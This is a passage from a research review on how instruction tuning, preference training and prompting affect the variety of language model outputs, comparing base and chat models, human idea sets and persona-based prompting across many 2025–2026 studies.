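DPO improved the answers but made their vocabulary less varied. At ρ = 0.4, DivPO kept the improvement in quality and raised the number of different words slightly above its original level. Its small lead over DPO in quality could be due to chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. At ρ = 0.5, the most permissive setting, any response in the upper half of the range of scores counts as good, and greater variety came with a sharp fall in quality.

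When models were asked for five keywords for a story with a given title, the DivPO model used 74.6% more distinct words than the DPO model, while its quality score was only 6.4% lower. The score came from a reward model trained on preferences, which may favour typical text. If so, it would have scored some of the rarer answers too low, and the real loss of quality would be smaller. Word counts are also a weak measure of whether the answers contain different ideas.

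Song describes two other methods that change the reward in similar ways: CrPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness, and one that gives unique answers more weight during training. If these methods succeed, they show that preference training can produce more varied answers. But they give only indirect evidence about what reduced variety in the first place, because a strong enough reward for variety could offset a loss from any source.

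### Diversity among acceptable answers

Some of the variety that preference training removes comes from poor answers. A model that often writes nonsense produces very different texts, but few are useful. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "effective semantic diversity", which discounts poor answers.

They wrote 108 programming tasks that specified the input to a function but left its purpose open, and generated 32 programs for each. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results, however different the code looked. These checks require no embeddings or human judges.

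Suppose two models each write 32 programs. The first produces 8 valid programs that all do different things, while the second produces 28 valid programs that do only 14 different things. The second model repeats itself more, but it gives a programmer who wants a range of working programs 14 to choose from instead of 8.

Shypula and colleagues found that, among models built from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, preference-trained versions had higher effective semantic diversity than versions with instruction tuning alone (d = 0.77, p = 0.002). The gain was large for reinforcement learning (d = 2.49) but not statistically significant for DPO. Among valid programs, the preference-trained versions' output was more repetitive, but they scored higher overall because they produced many more valid programs.

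Preference-trained models also scored higher in the same comparison with 100 story prompts (d = 1.54). GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of the stories and how much their concepts and themes overlapped, and the score multiplied the difference between two stories by the quality of each. Before the adjustment for quality, the preference-trained models' stories were considerably more alike (d = −2.39). Better writing can therefore raise the adjusted score even if the stories share more ideas.

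These results are a strong objection to the claim that preference training always reduces useful variety, but they fit the explanation that it concentrates probability among good answers. Its practical benefit also depends on how many answers were poor to begin with. Almost any recent model writes an acceptable metaphor about time, so preference training has few failures left to remove, and more repetition among the good answers would probably reduce useful variety.

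### Training on varied human answers

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether models can learn the right amount of variety from examples. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict sample answers, rather than preference training. The samples came from populations whose diversity the researchers could measure.

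The collision ratio is the chance that two of a model's answers match, divided by the chance that two answers from the target population match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers have the right amount of variety, a ratio of 2 means the model in effect chooses from half as many options as the population, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are too varied.

Four small Gemma and Qwen models answered questions from three large surveys, including the General Social Survey in the United States. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers varied less than people's. After enough fine-tuning on real survey responses, all four had median ratios close to 1 on all three surveys. On a collection of human solutions to programming problems, the ratios began between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both sides.

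There is a mathematical reason for this. If C(p) is the chance that two answers from the population p match, and C(q) is the same for the model q, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Supervised fine-tuning aims to reduce the divergence on the right. If it falls to 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most 0.1. For example, if 30% of pairs of people's answers match, between 20% and 40% of pairs of the model's answers must match. A model trained on too few examples can still err in either direction, as Skobelev and colleagues confirmed by training small models on artificial languages with known probabilities.

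The study is good evidence that language models can give varied answers. It does not show that more preference data would make their answers more varied, because preference training has a different target. Even with unlimited comparisons, a model trained optimally on them would overrepresent the answers that most raters like, and a typicality bias in the comparisons would remain. Fine-tuning on varied answers also requires a representative sample of them, which is easier to get for survey questions than for stories or business ideas.

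## Is the clustering already there before preference training?

Preference training starts from a model that already gives some answers higher probabilities than others. If that model compares time to a river in most of its answers, preference training may only strengthen existing clustering. Researchers have tried to find where the clustering begins by comparing base models with their trained versions and by testing the same model after each stage of training.

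### Base models and their trained versions

Base models gave more varied answers in most of these comparisons. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four models built from it: Meta's chat model, Llama-Instruct, and three models from successive stages of Tülu 3. The first stage is instruction tuning alone, the second adds DPO, and the third adds reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

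When the models had to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model came closest to choosing each number equally often. The trained versions all favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct picked it most of the time. The base model also chose 7 most often, so training seems to have magnified an existing preference. Raising the temperature did not undo this. It could make the smaller trained versions' next-token probabilities at least as spread out as the base model's, but the numbers they chose were still less even, apparently because much of the added probability went to text that was not a valid answer.

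West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. The opponent was a program that could see the probability of each of the model's possible moves and countered the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for versions with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

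| Version | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, instruction tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |

Instruction tuning and DPO both made the model more predictable, and which had the larger effect depended on the game. In hide-and-seek, the score dropped by 45 points with instruction tuning and by a further 36 with DPO. In rock-paper-scissors, the drops were 6 and 13 points. The 8-billion-parameter versions show the same pattern.

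West and Potts also held small poetry contests on four topics, including coffee and sleep. In each contest, people compared pairs of four-line poems drawn from five each by the base model, Llama-Instruct and the final Tülu 3. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant one, and it won only one contest for overall preference. Overall preference correlated more with pleasantness (average rank correlation 0.34) than with originality (−0.08). If the people who compare responses for preference training had similar tastes, they would favour pleasant poems over original ones, though four contests are not much evidence.

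Fortier and colleagues cite *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) as further evidence that base models are more varied. But that study mostly compared instruction-tuned models before and after preference training. Its only true base model, Llama 2, gave too many invalid answers to include.

Murthy and colleagues had each model simulate 150 people and name a colour for each of 199 words, twice per person. In a group whose members differ, one person's two answers are closer together than answers from two different people. Real people scored 15.82 on a measure of this gap, and no model came near that. Preference training lowered the models' scores by only about 0.5 on average, so most of the shortfall seems to predate that training.

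In a second task, people and models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the answers, Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of the same thing. Among real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for models by about 0.08. The effect was fairly consistent across the two tasks, except in the Gemma models at some settings.

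### Climate solutions and model size

People do not usually ask chatbots for random numbers or colour associations. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) instead asked models from eight families for the best response to climate change. They worded the question 64 ways and collected 50 answers to each wording. A language model listed the key terms in every answer, which kept irrelevant text from base models out of the comparison. The researchers measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of those terms.

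The base models, with around 8 billion parameters, gave the most varied outputs. Trained versions of similar size were less varied, and the largest trained versions, with 27 to 80 billion parameters, were less varied still. Peter and colleagues did not test any large base models, so it is unclear whether larger models lose more variety in training or have less to begin with. West and Potts's results do not settle this, because the larger Llama base model was worse than the smaller one at picking random numbers but better at hide-and-seek.

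Training also made the models propose renewable energy much more often, and social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less often. Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear in the large trained models' answers, but that figure is an odds ratio. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to about 83%, or roughly eight times as often.

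Requests about poverty and homelessness gave a similar result. The average distance between key terms fell from 0.71 for base models to 0.59 for large trained ones. Universal basic income came up more often and reform of landlordship less often.

However, some of the difference may come from the prompts, because the trained versions got an instruction while the base models got the beginning of a sentence to complete ("If I had to describe..."). The narrowing also varied with the kind of training. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically to answer questions about climate, kept more variety than the general-purpose trained models.

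### Instruction tuning or preference training?

Peter and colleagues treated all training after text prediction as one step, while Fortier and colleagues separated the stages. They gave four models the 100 open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues' main experiments and collected 50 answers to each request after every training stage. The table shows the average embedding similarity between answers to the same request.

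| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers are already strikingly similar after instruction tuning and that later stages add only modestly to this. That describes OLMo 3 well, but for Tülu 3, DPO raised similarity by 0.09 to 0.10, which is not a modest increase. Tülu 3's scores before DPO, 0.71 and 0.73, are also close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers expressing different ideas, so they may reflect little more than a shared topic and format.

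The requests that produced the most uniform answers were nearly the same at every stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between one stage and the next. Preference training therefore seems to have increased similarity for requests in general without changing which ones were most affected. Fortier and colleagues did not test base models on these requests, so we don't know how much of the similarity instruction tuning caused.

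Similarity after instruction tuning might also come from preference training in other models. Developers often use chatbots' answers as examples for instruction tuning, so a model could pick up the effects of another model's preference training before having any of its own. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, searched all the data used to train OLMo 3 after text prediction and found 78,958 stories, about three-quarters of them from datasets based on WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations.

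In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) argues that preference training causes most of the loss of variety. Liu asked models 200 factual questions, ten times each, and grouped answers whose spelling overlapped enough. For Zephyr, a chat model built from Mistral 7B, all ten answers fell into one group on 0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4.0% after DPO.

Those percentages amount to none, three and eight questions, which is weak evidence that one stage is responsible. The average number of groups per question fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 after instruction tuning and then to 8.01 after DPO. Next-token entropy supports Liu's argument better, since it fell from 1.18 to 1.06 after instruction tuning and then to 0.78 after DPO.

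The same test gave a different result on Tülu 3 8B, where the average number of groups fell from 9.46 to 9.02 with instruction tuning and then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning. In Fortier and colleagues' data, by contrast, Tülu's answers became considerably more alike after DPO. One study measured the spelling of answers to factual questions, and the other measured the meaning of answers to open-ended ones. The effect of preference training probably also depends on the data and methods used.

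Liu found the largest loss in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, where the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the chat model. Alibaba has not published the version between the two training stages, so nobody outside the company can say which stage was responsible. The figure also depends heavily on answer length. In a test on 50 questions, it fell from 32% with a 40-token limit to 8% with a 200-token limit. Because the questions were factual, some of the agreement may only reflect the model consistently giving the right answer.

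### Prompting a base model like an assistant

If the repetition is already present in base models, the right prompt should elicit it. Fortier and colleagues tested this on three base models, using metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. A plain prompt ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is") produced fairly varied metaphors. Llama 3.1 8B Base compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm.

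They then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, to imitate the start of an assistant's answer. Llama now used a river in 87% of its metaphors about time, while OLMo 3 7B used a thief in 85% and Qwen3 8B did so in 76%. Metaphors about the other topics were less concentrated. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow, in 30% to 51% of answers, and language to a bridge, in 21% to 56%.

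The clustering can occur without an assistant's voice. When the prompt instead began with three well-known metaphors about other topics, 82% of the metaphors about time used a river and 17% a thief. After three less conventional metaphors, the share using a river fell to 27%, and 71% of answers used one of 26 comparisons other than a river or a thief. A base model can therefore look varied or repetitive depending on the text before the answer, so any single comparison between a base model and a chat model is hard to interpret.

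These results are good evidence that a model can cluster strongly without preference training of its own, but weaker evidence that human writing alone produces the clustering, because the training data of recent base models also includes chatbots' answers. OLMo 3's text-prediction data, for instance, included some instruction examples. Qwen3 clustered with less prompting than the others, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included more text of this kind.

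The base models' most common metaphors also differ from those of the chat models. OLMo 3 7B Base most often compared time to a thief, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its later training stages all compare time to a river. If those samples are typical, later training changed which metaphor dominates. It may even have increased agreement between models, since the three base models were divided between the river and the thief.

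Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, did the reverse and removed the assistant format from instruction-tuned models. Chat software normally surrounds each request with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Yun and colleagues compared this full format with the bare request across five models and nine tasks, such as finishing a story or inventing a news item. The bare request gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons.

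For one set of story openings, the average embedding distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's continuations rose from 0.19 to 0.38 without the markers. The distance also rose, from 0.39 to 0.56, for a Tülu 3 model that had instruction tuning but no preference training. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the variety.

Each model had the same parameters in both conditions, so training had made the more varied answers less likely in the chat format but had not erased them. The Tülu result shows that this can happen without the model's own preference training. However, the diversity scores count irrelevant or incoherent text as variety, and a chat model may produce more such text without the usual chat markers, so some of the gain may be of little use to a reader.

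### Adding metaphors to the training data

To see what instruction tuning contributes, Fortier and colleagues instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Base themselves. They used 950 general examples of requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about the five test topics or used the comparisons they expected to find. The trained model still favoured particular comparisons for most topics: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its metaphors about hope were more mixed. On average, the most common comparison made up 39% of the answers on a topic.

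They then added one metaphor for each test topic and trained the model again from the start. When the added metaphor was the comparison the model already used most often for that topic, its share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it was the sixth most common comparison, it appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt comparisons with food, such as "time is a sandwich" and "nostalgia is a cupcake", and still wrote about rivers and photographs.

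Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can reveal and amplify a model's preferences but cannot introduce new ones. Their own follow-up suggests that this is too strong. The model learned to compare time to a sandwich when the training set included five to seven copies of that metaphor, and even seven copies are less than 1% of the examples. However, the model went through the whole set 14 times, so it saw each copy 14 times.

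One odd food metaphor in the training data also seems to have made the model's usual metaphor for nostalgia less common without replacing it. When the experiment adjusted all the model's parameters, the photograph's share of nostalgia metaphors fell from 79% to 32%, even though the model never used the cupcake. The fall was only four points for doubt and hope, so the effect was uneven, but it remains possible that more unusual training examples would make answers more varied.

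Fortier and colleagues had Claude write the original 30 metaphors, so the model may have learned some of a chatbot's style as well as a format. After this training, its favourites matched those of the same base model under the assistant prompt for only two of the five topics, time and doubt. For language, the base model had preferred a bridge to a map. Instruction tuning may therefore select among several preferences that a base model already has.

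Testing five topics and one fine-tuned model is enough to show that clustering can appear without any preference training by the researchers, but not to estimate how much of a commercial chatbot's repetition begins in the base model. Commercial developers use far more examples for instruction tuning, and a shift across thousands of them could have effects that adding one metaphor does not. Metaphors may also be a special case, because writers have compared time to a river for so long that almost any large collection of text will favour that comparison.

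### The lighthouse keeper

Short stories are a useful contrast because the details chatbots use most often are rare in human fiction. Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a version of OLMo 3, using five plain requests such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half contained a lighthouse. The name Elias occurred 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

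OLMo 3's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source. The name Elias was nearly as rare in the fiction used for text prediction (4.0 per million words) as in the novels. It was more common in the stories used for later training (52.7 per million), but still far less common than in the models' own stories. Only 3,053 of those training stories, about 4%, contained any of the eleven words. Even that count overstates the number of lighthouse stories, because the eleven words include ordinary ones such as "baker" and "mayor".

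*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes this as tracing the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno themselves are more cautious, and argue that these words' frequency in the training data cannot explain their dominance. They did not remove the 3,053 stories and retrain the model, which would have tested whether those stories were responsible.

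There is some evidence that preference training plays a part. At least one of the eleven words appeared in 3.0% of stories in the instruction-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training might steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, leaving gentle tales about lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. They did not test this. They also counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair, so it is unclear whether these words were more common in preferred stories than in rejected ones.

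The name Elias is rare in ordinary text, but its frequent use in stories could still have begun before preference training, because a rare name can be probable after a particular opening. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the text-prediction data did not predict which metaphors dominate. Hamilton and Mimno took their OLMo stories only from a fully trained model. The base model and intermediate versions are public, so researchers could count how often lighthouses appear in stories from each.

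## Why do many sessions with one model vary less than many people?

When 99 people suggest new products, each draws on different experiences, whereas 99 separate chatbot sessions all start from the same model and have no access to one another. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compares these two situations and proposes two causes for the model's lower diversity, both taken from research on human creativity.

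One cause is a lack of knowledge partitioning. Each person knows a different part of the world, so a physiotherapist might think of sore knees and a new parent of exercise during a baby's nap. A model has learned from many people but draws on one pooled distribution, so its sessions tend to begin with similar ideas. The other cause is fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones. Someone who begins with a smart water bottle may move on to a smart towel and a smart gym bag. Something similar can happen in a model, because its earlier ideas are part of the text it uses to generate the next one.

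### Counting combinations of categories

Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people through Prolific. To limit the chance that participants had used a chatbot, they kept only the 99 who had spent no more than a tenth of their time away from the survey page. Each person suggested ten fitness products, one after another. GPT-4o did the same in 99 separate sessions, and the researchers asked it each time for one new idea in a single sentence.

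Every idea then received three labels: the area of fitness it serves (nine options, such as strength or recovery), the psychological need it meets (nine, such as fun or convenience) and the form of the product (ten, such as an app or a wearable device). A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for example, is labelled strength, convenience and traditional equipment. There are 810 possible combinations (9 × 9 × 10), and the main results below are counts of the different combinations in a set of ideas.

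GPT-4o assigned the labels. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the ideas again, it agreed on 76.9% of individual labels. The counts are therefore quite noisy, but the conditions ranked in nearly the same order with either model's labels.

Deng and colleagues prefer categories to embeddings because uniform wording can make different ideas look alike. If a chatbot writes all its ideas in the same pattern and people do not, some of the gap in embedding similarity between chatbot and human ideas will come from style.

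The evidence that this happened here is mixed. In samples of ten participants, the gap between people and GPT-4o was 16.4 standard deviations when measured by each idea's similarity to the average of the others, and 5.0 to 6.8 with three category-based measures. But a second embedding method, which counts distinct concepts, gave 4.6. These standard deviations measure how much a score varies between samples, so a very stable measure will show a large gap even if the underlying difference is modest. In a more direct check, Terwiesch and colleagues rewrote all their product ideas in one style, and most of the gap remained. The category-based measures also miss some differences, because they count two quite different apps that make running fun as the same combination.

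### Within one session and across sessions

The 990 human ideas covered 208 combinations, and GPT-4o's 990 covered 89. In random samples of ten participants, or 100 ideas, the averages were 59.2 for people and 39.5 for GPT-4o. The ratio of human to model combinations grows from about 1.5 to 2.3 as the sets get larger, because further sessions with the model mostly repeat combinations from earlier ones.

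Within a session, GPT-4o's ideas vary as much as a person's. Deng and colleagues measured how many new categories each further idea added to a participant's list, and the average was 1.02 for both people and GPT-4o. Each idea has three labels, so a list of ten covers roughly 3 + 9 × 1.02, or 12, categories. People and GPT-4o differ when the ten ideas are the first ones from ten different participants.

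| Average number of categories covered | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ideas from one participant (estimated) | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| First ideas from ten participants | 14.3 | 8.7 |

Asking ten people for one idea each gives more variety than asking one person for ten, whereas GPT-4o gives more variety when asked for ten ideas in one session than for one idea in each of ten sessions. Ten first ideas covered an average of 9.0 combinations for people and 6.0 for GPT-4o. Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar pattern in ideas for products for students. GPT-4o's ideas had a diversity score of 0.452 when each came from its own session and 0.679 when it produced many per session.

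Earlier ideas may cause fixation in a model, but they also let it avoid repeating itself, and in these results a continued session produces a wider range of ideas than a series of fresh starts. Fixation in people looks severe when Deng and colleagues compare the observed rate of 1.02 new categories per idea with a maximum of three, but ideas from unconnected people would not reach that maximum either, because popular categories keep recurring. When one first idea is taken from each of ten people, each idea after the first adds only about 1.25 new categories. Compared with that rate, fixation removes about two categories from one person's list of ten ideas.

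If sessions varied little only because they start in the same place, a different starting point should increase diversity. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, included an experiment that started the model on a human idea, but diversity did not increase. The current version leaves out this experiment. One idea may be too weak a cue to change the direction of a whole session.

### Can pooled knowledge explain the gap?

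It seems natural that a model which pools everyone's knowledge would be less varied than the people it learned from, but the mathematics does not support this. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture over speakers. With a finite number of speakers, the probability of an idea is

P(idea) = Σₖ wₖ × P(idea | speaker k)

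where wₖ is the probability of speaker k given the text so far. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of what language models memorise, has a similar description: *SoK* (2023) treats a model's writing style as a mixture of the styles of the authors in its training data.

Drawing an idea from a perfect mixture is the same as picking a person at random and asking for one idea. The first ideas from 99 separate sessions would therefore be as varied as those from 99 randomly chosen people. The same person could be picked twice, but that hardly matters in a large population. Pooling alone cannot explain why GPT-4o's first ideas are so much more alike than people's.

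Pooling does not fit the results within sessions either. If GPT-4o drew every new idea from everyone's knowledge, one session should cover a wider range of ideas than one person's list, but it did not. If the model drew on one randomly chosen person's knowledge throughout each session, its ideas would vary as much as people's do, both within sessions and between them.

There is also evidence that a single model can be about as varied as a population. Skobelev and colleagues achieved this for survey answers by fine-tuning on real responses. Kang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models on five collections of conversations. If a model has learned the human distribution, people's messages should be about as predictable to it as its own. This was nearly true of the base models, but for the instruction-tuned versions, human text was much less predictable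 than their own. Average predictability measures variety only indirectly, and results for chat messages may not apply to product ideas, but the study suggests that most of the variety is lost after pretraining on many people's text.

Something must therefore sharpen the distribution or fix the speaker. Typicality bias in preference training could sharpen the distribution by making common answers even more common. Fixing the speaker means that every answer comes from the same character, here the helpful assistant. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning is meant to produce one consistent voice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related hypothesis that later training assembles the assistant's character from fragments of many speakers.

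Suppose there are four equally common kinds of people, and each kind splits its first ideas evenly between two products that nobody else suggests. The mixture contains eight products. If the speaker is always of the same kind, only two products remain. Sharpening would not change the mixture, because its products are all equally common. But if one kind made up 40% of people and the others 20% each, sharpening by squaring the probabilities would raise the larger kind's share of ideas from 40% to 57%.

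In terms of entropy,

H(idea) = H(idea | speaker) + I(idea; speaker)

The first term on the right is the average variety of a single speaker's ideas. The second, called mutual information, is the variety that comes from differences between speakers. Using only one speaker removes the second term, while sharpening can reduce both.

Pooled knowledge and the assistant's voice probably both reduce variation between sessions. Fortier and colleagues made base models' metaphors much more repetitive just by starting the answer with "Sure! Happy to help.", which suggests that the assistant's voice has an effect even without further training. Deng and colleagues list pooled knowledge, preference training and the way models sample their answers as causes, but they tested only finished chat models, so their experiments cannot separate these causes.

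### Ordinary people and famous founders

If every session uses the same model, giving each one a different persona might restore some variety. Deng and colleagues tried two sets of 99 personas. One contained well-known figures, mostly from the fitness industry, such as the founders of Peloton and Lululemon. The other was a random sample from a public collection of over 200,000 invented descriptions. Deng and colleagues call the people in this second set ordinary, although a few are unusual. They include a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, a software engineer unfamiliar with a particular search program and an award-winning ink chemist.

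GPT-4o's ideas covered 208 combinations with the ordinary personas, the same number as people's ideas, and 164 with the famous ones. The ordinary personas also raised the variety of first ideas to about the human level. Ten first ideas covered an average of 14.1 categories with the ordinary personas and 12.3 with the famous ones.

The founders nearly all work in fitness or something close to it, while the ordinary personas have more varied backgrounds, so the results don't show that fame makes a persona less useful. A set of famous people from cookery, law and astronomy might have done just as well. Deng and colleagues recommend judging a set of personas by how far apart its first ideas are, and that test fits the results better than any rule about ordinary people. When Terwiesch and colleagues tried increasingly eccentric personas and constraints, diversity did not rise steadily.

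Ordinary personas also increased fixation, with each further idea in a session adding 0.88 new categories instead of 1.02. A model answering as an ink chemist, for example, may keep returning to inks and dyes. The famous personas made no clear difference to fixation in GPT-4o.

The lists from ordinary personas were less varied than a real person's. A perfect mixture of speakers that had settled on one suitable speaker would produce lists about as varied as a real person's. Changing the persona therefore seems to restore the differences between sessions, but not the range a person shows within a single session. Sharpening could explain this, but so could following the persona too literally.

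Deng and colleagues compared groups by drawing 100 random samples of ten participants from each condition and running significance tests on the samples. Drawing more samples would make the p-values smaller without adding any participants, so small differences in the study warrant caution. The gap between people and the plain model is large enough to be convincing anyway, but the p-values are weak evidence of whether personas vary slightly more or slightly less than people.

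### Personas based on real participants

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had less success with personas. People wrote metaphors in English, some without AI and some with its help. Dong and Yakura then created a persona from each participant's background, including age, sex, ethnicity, education and first language, and had three models complete the same tasks. Every simulated set was less varied than every human set, including the set from people who had taken their ideas from AI. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of people working without AI.

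Many of the participants were not native English speakers, so Dong and Yakura also had the models write in those participants' native languages and translate the results. This made the metaphors more varied, but Claude's average similarity was still 0.528, compared with 0.457 for the most uniform human set.

The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement with Deng and colleagues. Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor's embedding was to the average of the others. On a measure of this kind, GPT-4o's fitness ideas scored 6.9 for diversity without personas and 8.5 with ordinary ones, while people's ideas scored 11.6. These personas closed the whole gap in combinations but only about a third of the gap in embeddings. They may have led GPT-4o to propose new kinds of product in much the same style, or the categories may be too coarse to capture the remaining differences.

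The personas also differed. An occupation or hobby gives the model a subject to write about, which age and education do not. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits fits many people, who would all answer differently. A model that reproduced this variation would give varied answers even if every session had the same persona. Neither persona study tested this, although doing so would show whether the model's answers still vary less than people's once the speaker is described.

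### Listing ideas and then revising them

To reduce fixation, Deng and colleagues adapted a prompt from earlier work on brainstorming. GPT-4o first listed ten ideas as short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more varied, and finally described each in a sentence. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. When the prompt included a persona, the researchers also asked the model to consider what that person would value.

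A new group of people followed a similar procedure. They wrote ten short summaries on one page and then revised and extended them, with instructions to make the ideas more distinct. After exclusions, 83 people remained, so the table counts combinations for 83 participants in every group.

| Source of ideas | One idea at a time | List, then revise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 152 |
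| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 190 | 240 |

With both the personas and the new procedure, GPT-4o covered 22% more combinations than people who wrote one idea at a time. The procedure raised the number of new categories per idea from 1.02 to 1.35 without personas and from 0.88 to 1.07 with them. Without personas, it made first ideas only slightly more varied, so it mainly widened the range within each session.

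People showed no measurable gain. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because a line of thought is hard to leave once started. Another possible reason is that rewriting ten ideas is tedious, and people on a paid survey can finish sooner by adding a few words to each. A model, by contrast, will write ten new descriptions whenever it is prompted to.

Most of the benefit seems to come from planning all ten ideas together rather than from revising them. When GPT-4o revised lists that it had already written one idea at a time, the number of combinations rose only from 85 to 103 without personas and from 190 to 203 with them, about a quarter of the gain from the full procedure in each case. Short titles may also help, since they give the model less finished text to imitate when it writes the next idea. Deng and colleagues did not test a list without revision, which would have shown how much each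 step contributes.

### Newer models and the quality of the ideas

The main results come only from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Deng and colleagues have since repeated the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same prompts and personas. The table gives the number of combinations for 99 sessions. The human figure is still 208.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
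|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| List, then revise | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Famous personas | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary personas, list, then revise | 264 | 263 | 274 |

Without the remedies, the newer models generally produced less varied ideas than GPT-4o, but the same remedies worked on them. GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were especially uniform, with ten of them covering 4.2 categories on average, compared with three for ten identical ideas. Ten of Gemini's covered 9.1, slightly more than GPT-4o's. Deng and colleagues suspect that training for reliability is pushing some models towards one preferred starting point, which is plausible but untested.

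The advantage of ordinary personas over famous ones is less certain in the newer models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference of 26 combinations could be due to chance (p = 0.07 in a test that reshuffled whole sessions). In that model, famous personas also increased fixation about as much as ordinary ones did.

All of these experiments asked for fitness products, and the human answers came from one group of online participants. The difference in variety between people and sessions might be smaller for requests that depend less on personal experience, such as names for a café.

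Deng and colleagues also did not measure the quality of the ideas. A combination counts even if the product it describes makes no sense, so careless answers could raise the human total, and far-fetched answers could raise the model's. The instruction to make ideas bolder could easily make them less feasible. A company that used the combined prompt would get more kinds of product to choose from, but the study does not show how many would be worth developing.

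## Which changes to the prompt bring out less typical answers?

People who use a chatbot can change their prompts but not its training. Deng and colleagues found that ordinary personas and a list-then-revise procedure can make answers from separate sessions with one model as varied as those from a group of people. Other researchers have tried simpler changes, such as asking for several answers at once or adding a word like "creative". Most of these changes increase variety by at least one measure, but few of the studies checked whether the answers were still good.

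### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues call their method Verbalized Sampling. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A prompt in this style might read:

> Write five very short stories about a bear. Give each one a probability. Pick them at random from all the stories you could write.

A stricter version asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

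The method is based on the idea that each kind of request has its own typical reply. A request for one joke typically gets a familiar joke, whereas a request for five gets a list of different ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities goes further, because it leads the model to describe the range of answers it learned from human text. They prove that even a model that always gives the same reply to a request could reproduce the base model's whole distribution if that reply includes probabilities, while a plain list can only give each answer equal weight.

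The proof shows only what such a reply could contain, which may differ from what a model writes. It also depends on using the stated probabilities to choose among the answers. In the writing experiments, the five answers apparently counted equally, so any advantage over a plain list must have another cause. Mentioning probabilities may prompt the model to include less likely answers.

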